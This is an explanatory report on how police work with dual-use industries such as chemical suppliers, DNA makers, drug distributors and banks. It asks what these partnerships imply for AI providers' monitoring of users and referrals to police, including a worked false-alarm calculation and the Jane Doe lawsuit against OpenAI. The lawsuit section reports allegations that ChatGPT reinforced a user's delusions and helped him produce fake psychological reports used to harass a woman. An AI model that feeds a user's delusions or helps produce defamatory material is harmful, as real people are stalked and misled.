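# What police partnerships with dual-use industries teach about preventing AI misuse

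## How police work with industries whose products can be misused

Police and security agencies in many countries ask private companies to help them prevent attacks and other serious crimes. These companies sell dual-use products or services, which have both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. A chemical that farmers need can go into a bomb, and a bank account can hide the proceeds of fraud. Agencies ask the companies to identify their customers, learn the signs of suspicious behavior, and report what they notice. Chemical suppliers, drug distributors and banks have worked under such arrangements for many years, and some makers of synthetic DNA have joined them.

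The same idea now applies to frontier AI providers, the companies that give the public or businesses access to the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

### Why police turn to sellers

Police cannot watch everyone who buys a dual-use product. In 2007 the FBI had about 13,000 agents for the whole United States. Jeffrey Muller, who ran its unit for countering weapons of mass destruction, said in the FBI's *WMD Prevention* (2007) that the bureau lacked "the resources to be everywhere", but that its partnerships with companies meant it did not have to be.

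Most purchases are also legal. The US National Academies' *New Report Calls for Greater Oversight of Precursor Chemicals* (2017) summarizes a committee's study of chemicals that people can turn into homemade explosives. Industry tracks these chemicals through much of the supply chain, but oversight weakens towards the end, where the public buys them. A terrorist could lawfully buy enough material to make explosives in ordinary shops. A shop worker may therefore be the only outsider who meets the buyer while there is still time to intervene.

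A seller trying to spot a dangerous customer has very little to go on, because honest customers can buy the same things. Nearly all customers are honest, so the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everyone being watched, is tiny. This lowers a programme's precision, the share of its alarms or reports that concern a real threat.

### The four parts of a programme

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), the EU law on chemicals that can be used to make explosives, is a convenient guide because it contains every part of a full programme. According to the European Commission, it aims to limit the public's access to these chemicals and to ensure that the authorities learn of suspicious transactions.

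This work starts with customer screening, which means checking who a customer is and whether the stated use is plausible before supplying them. Banks call this "know your customer". Under EU law, a company that sells a restricted chemical to a business must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, and judge whether the use fits the trade. Private individuals need a government licence, which only some countries issue. The rough counterpart in AI is trusted access, where a provider gives users who have passed a check capabilities that it blocks for everyone else.

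Sellers also need to know which warning signs to look for. The EU law's list includes customers who cannot plausibly explain what the product is for, who refuse to prove their identity, or who insist on an unusual way of paying. For prescription drugs, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*, a database opened in 2019, collects reports of orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart from the normal pattern. A tripwire is an arrangement in which a business learns certain warning signs and agrees to call the police when it sees them. The FBI's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page uses the term for the bureau's own early-warning network.

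A suspicious-order report is a seller's report to an authority about an order that is unusual in size, pattern or frequency, or otherwise suspect. A bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. Schemes differ in how strong the suspicion must be before a report is required. The EU law requires a seller to report within 24 hours of concluding that there are "reasonable grounds" to suspect that the buyer means to make explosives, even if the sale never went through. The current US federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, requires a bank to report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain kinds of wrongdoing involving at least $5,000. The bank normally has 30 days, but it must also telephone the police at once if the matter is urgent.

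Finally, someone has to receive the reports. Each EU country must run a 24-hour contact point for them. American banks send theirs to FinCEN, the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury.

### Voluntary and compulsory schemes

Governments can ask companies to help prevent misuse or require them to. The U.S. Code's *Suspicious orders* provision requires each drug distributor to design and run a system that identifies suspicious orders, to make sure the system complies with privacy law, and to notify the DEA of what it finds. According to a list from UCLA, the duty covers hospitals, pharmacies, researchers and teaching institutions if they distribute controlled drugs.

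Requiring companies to report changes how they behave. A bank that fails to file a suspicious activity report may be breaking the law. If it does file, federal law shields it from liability and bars it from telling the customer. Filing is therefore the safe course when a bank is in doubt, and this predictably leads to defensive reporting, which means filing doubtful reports mainly to avoid blame or penalties.

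Voluntary schemes put less of that pressure on companies, but a careless company can stay out. The clearest case is synthetic DNA, which manufacturers make to order for laboratories. Someone could order part of a dangerous virus, so many companies check orders through a trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) quotes Emily Leproust, head of Twist Bioscience, a leading manufacturer, as saying that the vast majority of these companies are "good actors" but some are not.

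As of 2026, no country had passed a law requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual. The United States came closest in 2024, when it made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order paused that plan in May 2025. Pressure for a law has grown since. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. California legislators took up similar requirements in Assembly Bill 1864. In June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN,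 2026).

Compulsory schemes can also lapse. *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a US scheme that from 2007 required the riskiest chemical facilities to meet security standards and accept inspections. It covered about 3,200 of some 45,000 sites and dealt mainly with the security of the sites themselves. Its legal authority expired in July 2023, and the facilities now decide for themselves what protection they need. A voluntary programme called ChemLock still offers them free help. But voluntary programmes need staff too, and the number of federal staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Companies told GAO that they had less contact with the government as a result.

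Nobody has shown that one approach is best in every case. The National Academies study compared a ban on retail sales, a licence for buyers, a register of purchases, and a package of extra outreach, training and reporting. It found none of them clearly best, though its committee lacked the time and mandate for a full analysis.

### Six industries compared

Online platforms, such as social networks, are the closest comparison to AI providers because they also hold what people write. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes cases to the police.

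| Industry | What the company sees | Who the customers are | Who receives reports | Is reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | The product, the amount and the payment; for restricted products, also identity and stated use | Businesses, farms and the general public | National contact points in the EU; the FBI in the US | Yes in the EU; mostly voluntary in the US |
| Synthetic DNA | The sequence and the customer's details | Universities, laboratories and biotechnology companies | The FBI, in the US | No national law required it as of 2026 |
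| Prescription drugs (US) | Each order, and the customer's past orders | Pharmacies, hospitals and clinics that hold a DEA registration | The DEA | Yes |
| Banks (US) | Identity, accounts and transactions | People and businesses with accounts | FinCEN | Yes |
| Online platforms (US) | Account details, posts, and messages that the platform can read | The general public | NCMEC for child sexual abuse material; police for threats | Yes for child sexual abuse material; mostly voluntary for threats |
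| AI providers (US) | Account details, conversations and automated flags | The general public, and businesses that build on the models | NCMEC for child sexual abuse material; police for threats | Yes for child sexual abuse material; no clear duty for planned violence |

A drug distributor has an advantage over a chatbot provider because all its customers are registered with the agency that receives its reports, and it knows what each of them normally orders. Chatbot users don't have to register with any such agency.

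The law on AI providers is also much thinner. In May 2026, companies had no clear legal obligation to report violent plans that users disclosed to chatbots, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026). American states have passed many AI laws, but most cover other subjects. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the common themes of laws on companion chatbots: telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and not posing as licensed professionals. The laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful models centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

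### What an AI provider can and cannot see

An AI provider sees much more of a customer's thinking than a shop does, because it has their conversations, in which people often explain at length what they want and why. It also has account details, such as an email address.

No staff could read every conversation people have with an AI system, so software checks them first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. An alert from these systems, called a flag, means that a conversation or account may break the rules, but no person has looked at it yet. Members of the public can also send in complaints, according to OpenAI's *Transparency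 & content moderation* (2026).

Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it and look for patterns over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may look different among many others. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for deeper investigation, which happens only a small share of the time.

An AI provider has large gaps in what it knows about a user, because it does not see what they buy, whom they meet or what they do offline. OpenAI accepts that someone planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing in a chat. Providers also miss what users do with other tools. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their owners used ChatGPT together with social media accounts and other services to commit cybercrime, so the chat logs held only part of the activity.

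Often the provider does not really know who the user is, either. Constantin reports that OpenAI estimates from behaviour and other signals whether someone is under 18, and that adults wrongly treated as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. Where a business builds its own product on a provider's model, the provider may know the business but nothing about the product's users.

Downloaded models are the hardest for developers to monitor. Some companies, including OpenAI (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026), release open-weight models, whose files anyone can copy and run on their own computer. Conversations with these copies never pass through the developer's systems, so the developer can't flag them.

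### Referrals and data requests

Police can get information about a user from a company in two ways, which news coverage often confuses. A referral is a report about a user that a company sends to the police on its own initiative. A data request is a demand the police make for user data, usually backed by a subpoena, order or warrant.

Police requests for user data are subject to outside checks. Under OpenAI's (2026) US policy, police need at least a subpoena or its equivalent for account data and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the case is exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, police can ask without legal papers, but they must explain why there is no time to get them, and OpenAI decides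 whether to disclose the data. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

No judge reviews a referral before the company makes it. The company applies its own reporting threshold, the level of evidence and danger at which it refers a case to the police. OpenAI's threshold is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Where a company sets this threshold matters a great deal. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* recounts that in 2025 OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without telling the police.

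The public figures give only a rough sense of scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for the previous six months. In the same period, the company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse material. The 200-odd referrals to law enforcement are harder to interpret because, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI gave no baseline to measure them by. Readers cannot judge from the number alone whether the company reports too many people or too few.

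Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes many users' anger when OpenAI disclosed, partway through a long post about mental health, that it scans conversations and may call the police. People tell a chatbot things they would never tell a chemical supplier. Anyone who wants to build a similar programme at an AI company therefore has to ask which parts of the older programmes still work when the company sees conversations instead of purchases, and how much of its users' privacy and trust it would give up by adopting them.

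## Choosing the warning signs and counting the false alarms

Every tripwire needs a list of warning signs. If the list is too short, a shop can sell to a bomber without noticing, and if it is too long, the police spend their time on gardeners and school science departments. The FBI has drawn up such lists for American businesses for more than twenty years. An AI provider could copy its method fairly easily, but matching its results would be harder, because the provider watches far more people and has to judge words instead of orders.

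### How the FBI's tripwires work

The FBI set up Operation Tripwire in 2003. Agents visit businesses, in person if they can, and explain which customers they would like to hear about. *Tripping Up Terrorists*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS, reports that about 30 industries were taking part, including chemical companies, gun shops and beauty supply stores. The FBI adds industries as new cases come up. For example, it added hobby shops after the arrest of a man who had plotted to attack the Pentagon with model aircraft.

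FBI agents leave cards that list warning signs, such as unusually large purchases and large cash payments. Michael Clancy, a section chief in the FBI's Counterterrorism Division, told ASIS that nothing on the cards was "earth shattering". The agents also ask staff to talk to customers and judge from their answers whether something seems wrong. A worried employee then calls the nearest Joint Terrorism Task Force, the FBI's local counterterrorism team.

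Suppliers of chemical and biological materials get closer attention. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a weapons-of-mass-destruction (WMD) coordinator who meets local companies and gives them guidance. One FBI booklet for these suppliers, *Community Outreach Program for Manufacturers and Suppliers of Chemical and Biological Agents*, mostly describes suspicious customer behaviour. The warning signs include a new customer whose identity is unclear or who dodges routine technical questions, a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's business, odd requests about shipping or labelling, and a buyer who turns down the training or warranty that most buyers want. Reporting is voluntary, and the form has a space for the signs that the customer matched, so an agent can see at once why the supplier was worried.

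The booklet also lists materials, but the FBI gave up on listing equipment, explaining that there were too many legitimate uses and that the choices were "practically limitless". Anyone who tries to list dangerous topics for a chatbot will run into the same problem.

The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI developed the *Bomb-Making Materials Awareness Program* for ordinary shops, whose employees the department calls the "first line of defense". The program relies on local police to hand out leaflets to businesses. In July 2021 the FBI and CISA, the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, built on it with a campaign called Operation Flashpoint. They launched the campaign at a hardware shop in Mississippi as a 90-day pilot with events in several other cities, according to Security Magazine's *CISA, FBI launch Operation Flashpoint to raise awareness* (2021). They hoped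 to reach the roughly 250,000 American businesses that sell, use or distribute materials that can go into bombs.

CISA's *Operation Flashpoint* describes the campaign's training video, in which a shop manager learns from the news that police have arrested two suspects in a school bombing, and two of his employees remember serving the bomber the week before. The warning signs were the bomber's particular mix of items, his use of cash, and his reluctance to talk. He had not bought an unusual amount of anything. Each sign means little alone, since plenty of honest people pay cash and dislike chatting to shop staff.

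Most staff will never need the training. Security Magazine reported 2,061 bomb threats, suspicious packages and device-related incidents across the country in 2020. Even if each had begun with a purchase from a different business, fewer than one in a hundred of the 250,000 businesses would have made such a sale that year, and a bomb threat requires no purchase. People forget warnings they never use. *FBI Letter Warns of Fertilizer Purchases for Explosives* (Sandell, 2011) reports that the FBI's Denver office wrote to farm supply stores in February 2011 to remind them what to watch for. A spokesman called the letter a "reengagement" and said no new threat had prompted it.

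### A bomber and a drug maker

The best-known success came that same month. Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Texas, ordered a toxic industrial chemical that has ordinary uses but can also be used to make an explosive. The supplier, Carolina Biological Supply, delivered it only to businesses, according to ASIS, and Aldawsari wanted it sent to a freight company that would hold it for him. The supplier reported the order to the FBI on 1 February 2011.

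The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) describes the rest of the case. The freight company sent the package back and called the police. Aldawsari then told the supplier, falsely, that he was connected with a university and wanted the chemical for "off-campus, personal research". Frustrated by questions about the order, he cancelled it and ordered from another company. By then the FBI had his name. Agents watched him and searched his flat, where they found equipment and a journal about his plans for an attack. He had also emailed himself lists of possible targets, including dams and the home of former president George W. Bush. Agents arrested him on 23 February, about three weeks after the first report, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

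This is strong evidence that a tip from a seller can stop an attack, but weaker evidence for Tripwire itself. ASIS credits the programme with teaching the supplier to call the FBI, while the Department of Justice praises "the keen observations of private citizens" and doesn't mention Tripwire or say whether anyone had ever briefed the freight company. In December 2010, Aldawsari had already bought other chemicals he needed, apparently without alarming anyone. The supplier's suspicion mattered because the supplier acted on it by reporting him. If it had only refused the order, he would have carried on with the next company.

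The other case began in May 2010, when Clancy ran the task force in Richmond, Virginia. A Home Depot that had received the Tripwire cards reported four people who had bought its whole stock of acetone, a common solvent that can also be used to make explosives. A nearby branch of Lowe's, another hardware chain, then reported the same people. Finally, a small independent hardware shop reported that they wanted as much acetone as the owner could get. The FBI set up a command post, launched a major investigation and tracked down the buyers, who were making synthetic marijuana.

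Clancy counted this as a success because shop staff had recognised something odd and known whom to call. That is fair for the training, but the warning signs are harder to judge. The staff were right that something was wrong but mistaken about what it was, so the tip is a hit if the programme is meant to catch criminals of any kind and a false alarm if it is meant to catch bombers. An AI provider would face the same choice. It could make its precision look much better by counting every drug user and petty fraudster it found as a hit, but its users would then have good reason to wonder what the system was for.

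John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks the whole approach wastes money. He told ASIS that an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million, compared with 1 in 22,000 for murder, so the police would do better to solve murders. The FBI followed up every tip, "even the ones that sound absolutely harmless", as Clancy put it, and could not say what this cost because Tripwire had no separate budget line. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that the trouble comes when the police ignore the one tip that turns out to be real. Both points are reasonable, and choosing between them depends on how many harmless tips the police must check for each real one, but neither man gave a figure.

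### Why the signs work for a supplier

Aldawsari's supplier could spot a suspicious order more easily than a hardware shop can. Few members of the public order the chemical he ordered, and most buyers have a business, a business address and a reason, so a private person who wanted it held at a freight depot stood out immediately. So many people buy solvents in a hardware shop that a clerk has to wait for something much more extreme, such as four people emptying the shelves.

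The supplier also had a physical order to look at. Someone who buys a chemical has spent money, given a delivery address, and moved some way from thinking about something towards doing it. Many people have violent thoughts they never act on, and far fewer try to buy the materials.

Suppliers could also ask the customer a question, which takes little effort. Honest customers can usually answer in a sentence, and that settles most doubts without anyone calling the police. Aldawsari gave a false answer that didn't fit his delivery address and then cancelled, so the supplier learned more from his reaction than from the order.

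### What counts as a warning sign in a conversation

An AI provider has little of this. Suppose a user asks how quickly the police usually reach a school after an alarm. The user may be a thriller writer, a member of a school safety committee, a journalist, a pupil who is frightened of a classmate, or a pupil who is planning an attack. Any of them could type the same words, so the provider cannot tell from the question alone who is asking.

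Fiction is a particular problem because good fiction about violence needs plausible detail. Researchers ask about extremist groups and weapons because that is their job. Angry people say they would like to kill their boss, and nearly all of them never act on it. Some users are drunk or joking, and some are testing what the chatbot will do. A filter that reacts to violent words will flag many harmless users and miss a careful planner who asks bland questions.

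The closest thing to the supplier's evidence is a request that doesn't fit the user's story, as Aldawsari's didn't. For example, a user might claim to be writing a novel but give the real name and address of an ex-wife. Evidence that a person has moved from talk to action, such as setting a date, already having a weapon or visiting the place, is also a stronger warning sign than violent language. A pattern over several weeks, such as anger that comes to focus on one person, is a stronger sign too.

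A chatbot can ask what the information is for, as a clerk would, but the user loses nothing by lying and the provider can seldom check the answer. The supplier could compare Aldawsari's story with his address and with its other customers, while the AI provider may have only an email address.

In a few cases, a chatbot provider may hold far better evidence than any shop could. The most damning evidence against Aldawsari was his journal and the messages he had sent himself, which the FBI found only after the supplier had reported him. People now type thoughts like these into chatbots. But the provider has to find those few cases among an enormous number of conversations that look similar.

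### Counting the false alarms

The numbers below are invented to show how the sum works. They do not describe any real company.

Suppose an AI provider has 1 billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning a violent attack. Its software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 900 planners and about 1 million people who are not planning an attack, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be a planner.

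Next, people review the flags. Suppose they are good at it and keep 80% of the real cases but only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 720 real cases and 10,000 false ones, so precision is about 7%. If the company sent all the remaining cases to the police, about 14 out of every 15 referrals would concern someone who was planning nothing harmful.

If a chemical supplier had 10,000 customers, one of whom was a planner, software of the same quality would flag about 10 innocent customers and have a 90% chance of catching the planner. Precision would be about 8% before any review, and would rise to about 88% if staff checked the flags as well as the AI provider's reviewers do. The difference from the AI provider's results comes entirely from the base rate, which is one in 10,000 for the supplier and one in a million for the AI provider.

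Assuming one planner among 10,000 customers is generous, since most suppliers will have none in any given year. Every flag at those suppliers will be false. Low precision is still tolerable when flags are rare and quick to check, and here there are only about ten, which someone can deal with by phone in an afternoon.

The police, however, receive tips from all the shops. If each of the 250,000 businesses in Flashpoint's audience made one mistaken report a year, the FBI would have that many bad leads to follow. The scheme is workable only because clerks clear up most doubts themselves.

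The result for the AI provider depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| What changes | Real cases kept | False cases kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting example) | 720 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Software catches 99% of planners | 792 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Software catches 50% of planners | 400 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Reviewers keep every real case they see | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
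| There are 10,000 planners | 7,200 | 10,000 | 42% |
| There are 100 planners | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Software flags 0.01% of other users | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Software flags 1% of other users | 720 | 100,000 | 0.7% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags | 720 | 50,000 | 1.4% |

Catching more planners hardly improves precision. Raising the share caught from 90% to 99% adds only 72 real cases to 10,000 false alarms, though it is still worth doing because each of those cases might end in a massacre. Cutting the false alarms tenfold, whether in the software or at review, raises precision from 7% to 42%. A tenfold rise in the number of planners has the same effect, because precision depends only on the ratio of real cases flagged to false alarms.

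The provider does not control how many planners there are, and nobody knows the number. So even a company that had measured its software perfectly could not work out the software's precision in advance. It would have to follow up a sample of its reports to see how many were real.

The other assumptions are also linked, though the table doesn't show it. A provider can usually reduce false flags by making the software stricter, but stricter software misses more planners. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 0.01% of innocent users but catches only 60% of planners. After review, the company has 480 real cases and 1,000 false ones. Precision rises to 32%, which the police would much prefer, but 520 planners get through, up from 280.

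The example also assumes that the software wrongly flags 0.1% of users over the whole period. If the period is a year and the software makes that many mistakes every month, it produces about 12 million false flags instead of 1 million, and precision after review falls to about 0.6%.

Review is the most expensive step. If each flag takes ten minutes to read, a million flags take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. Those reviewers would also read the private conversations of about a million people who had planned nothing. Users have begun to object to such review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

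A second round of review would help less than the first. The 10,000 innocent people still flagged after the first round are the ones who most resemble real planners, such as a novelist with a realistic plot, so a second reader can't expect to dismiss 99% of them again. New information would help more. A police officer who visits the user, or checks whether they have bought a weapon, can find evidence that isn't in the conversation, but a police visit harms the user if they are innocent.

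Searching a smaller group is more promising. Suppose the provider checks only the 10 million accounts that have already broken its rules on violence, and half of the planners are among them. These users write about violence more than most, so assume the software wrongly flags 1% of them, ten times the earlier rate. Reviewers then read about 100,000 conversations instead of a million. After review, there are 360 real cases and 1,000 false ones, a precision of about 26%. But the provider never checks the other 500 planners, so this works well only if an earlier violation is a good clue to who is dangerous.

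OpenAI made 200-odd referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the 10,720 cases left after review in the example, presumably in part because of its reporting threshold. The small number suggests that OpenAI is not overwhelming the police with reports, but nobody can calculate the precision of its referrals without knowing how the cases turned out. The National Academies found similar gaps in the evidence on chemical controls.

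### When a company dismisses a real danger

Missed dangerous users are harder to count than false alarms, because a company may never learn about them. In the starting example, the software misses 100 planners and the reviewers dismiss another 180. A lawsuit in California concerns a man who, according to his former girlfriend, was one such user.

The woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe on 9 April 2026. Her law firm, Edelson PC, set out her account in its *Complaint* (2026). She alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. She says he also used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

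On 28 August 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, stood by its decision and would consider no more appeals. The next day it apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access. Over the following days he sent the company a link to one of the reports on Doe and told it that getting his full account back was "a matter of life or death".

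Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She named the man as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support worker replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. In the following weeks he left her threatening voicemails, and in January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. On 8 April it released him and dismissed the charges because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

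All this is one side's account. Doe's lawyers write that a human reviewer restored the account even though it held conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued. She knew those titles from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. Elsewhere in the complaint, her lawyers cite the same titles as evidence that he was getting worse after the restoration. So it isn't clear that a reviewer could have seen them in August.

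One of the titles may also be innocent. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that "Fetal suffocation calculation" probably refers to the man's theory that mothers' sleep apnea deprives unborn babies of air. He admits he is guessing, but one of the man's files listed in the complaint is about fetal asphyxiation from maternal sleep apnea, which supports his reading.

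An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the filing, had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", and had kept improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world help (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also said it had suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If Doe is right, OpenAI had already banned and reinstated him the previous August, and she had warned the company about him in November.

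In court, OpenAI argued that an order to cut the man off from ChatGPT could violate his right to free speech. Volokh agreed that the procedure raised serious concerns, especially as the man had no chance to be heard, though OpenAI was free to choose to drop him as a customer. But on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. On 27 May Doe's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), still listed the suit among its AI cases and mentioned no ruling on it. OpenAI has taken a firmer position in another case, over a shooting at Florida State University, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

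If Doe's allegations are true, the failure in August has two possible explanations. The flag may have been right, and someone overruled it too quickly. Or the flag may have been wrong about weapons, because a man who writes at length about mass suffocation in the womb could easily set off a filter for mass-casualty attacks. In that case OpenAI correctly said he was not building a weapon but missed the danger he posed to one woman. Reviewers can keep making this mistake if they check only whether the flag was correct, so they also need to check whether anything else in the account suggests that someone is in danger.

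Doe's message in November should have been easier to judge than any flag. She knew the man, named him and could describe what he was doing outside ChatGPT, which OpenAI had no other way of seeing. Some people make false complaints about former partners, so OpenAI would still have had to check. But far fewer people report being stalked by a user than set off an automatic filter, and a much larger share of the reports are likely to be right. A provider should therefore read such reports before the flags, and check whether it has already flagged the same account.

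## Checking customers before they get access

By the time Doe wrote to OpenAI, the man she was warning about had been using ChatGPT for months. Customer screening happens before the seller supplies anything. Makers of synthetic DNA screen more thoroughly than most industries because they check the order as well as the customer. AI companies now have to decide who may use their most capable models, and the DNA trade is the closest example they have to follow.

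### Two checks on a DNA order

*Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from ASPR, the preparedness agency of the US health department, describes both checks. A customer orders DNA by sending the manufacturer a sequence, the string of letters that represents the molecule. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes. The order contains a "sequence of concern" if the closest match belongs to a virus, bacterium or toxin on the government's control lists, unless the same stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism. The exception matters because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.

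ASPR asks DNA sellers to verify every customer's identity, but to look into a customer's legitimacy only when the software finds a sequence of concern. The seller then asks what the DNA is for and looks for signs of a real research programme, such as a university post, a grant, published papers, a biosafety officer or proof that the customer's institution has approved the work. Sellers should look only at professional information. They should also tell customers when an order contains a sequence of concern, and customers who already know this can send evidence of their legitimacy with the order.

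This arrangement is easy for almost everybody. Someone who orders a harmless gene only has to prove who they are to get it. The time-consuming questions go to a small group who mostly expect them, since a scientist working on a regulated virus already deals with biosafety paperwork.

If the answers don't resolve the concern, ASPR tells the seller to refuse the order and contact the FBI. The seller should also seek help from the FBI or the Department of Commerce if it has reason to think the customer may break US law, even by accident. A scientist might do so by not realising that a shipment abroad needs an export licence. The FBI therefore hears about an order only after someone at the company has asked questions and is still worried.

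An AI provider can copy this sequence of steps by asking for evidence only from people who want help with something sensitive. The software check is much harder to copy. It works for genes because laboratories that want the same gene send the same letters, which a computer can look up, but people who want the same dangerous help from a chatbot can ask for it in countless ways.

### Who has to screen

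For years, gene-synthesis companies did not have to screen their customers. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued its first guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice, and the industry turned it into its own standards, which it updated in 2017. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which several large manufacturers founded in 2009, did most of this work. Its members screen sequences and customers under a common protocol. The consortium has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, a large share for a voluntary group.

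The 2024 framework was meant to reach companies outside the consortium through their customers. Scientists with federal life-science grants could buy only from suppliers that followed the rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers could choose commercial, open-source or in-house software to search for sequences of concern, applying federal standards where these existed, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The executive order that paused the framework in May 2025 also directed agencies to revise or replace it.

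The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy is still tied to federal funding but relies much less on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must send orders to a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both screeners and suppliers, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

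Scientists who buy from anyone else can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so a careless postdoc could put colleagues' grants at risk. This should make universities police their own purchasing, which is probably the aim.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Even then, the United States will require screening only as a condition of federal funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals will not be covered. A supplier that also serves federally funded scientists may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* adds that California may impose further requirements on some buyers and their suppliers.

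Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but identified gaps, according to comments to the journal *Science* summarised in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, apply only to new ones. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but doesn't require it.

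The same policy changes what reaches the FBI. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, while suppliers will report the concerns they could not resolve. Screeners will report before anyone has questioned the customer, so the government will learn the names of some scientists who have good reasons for their orders and were flagged only because they study dangerous organisms. It will not receive a list of everyone who buys DNA.

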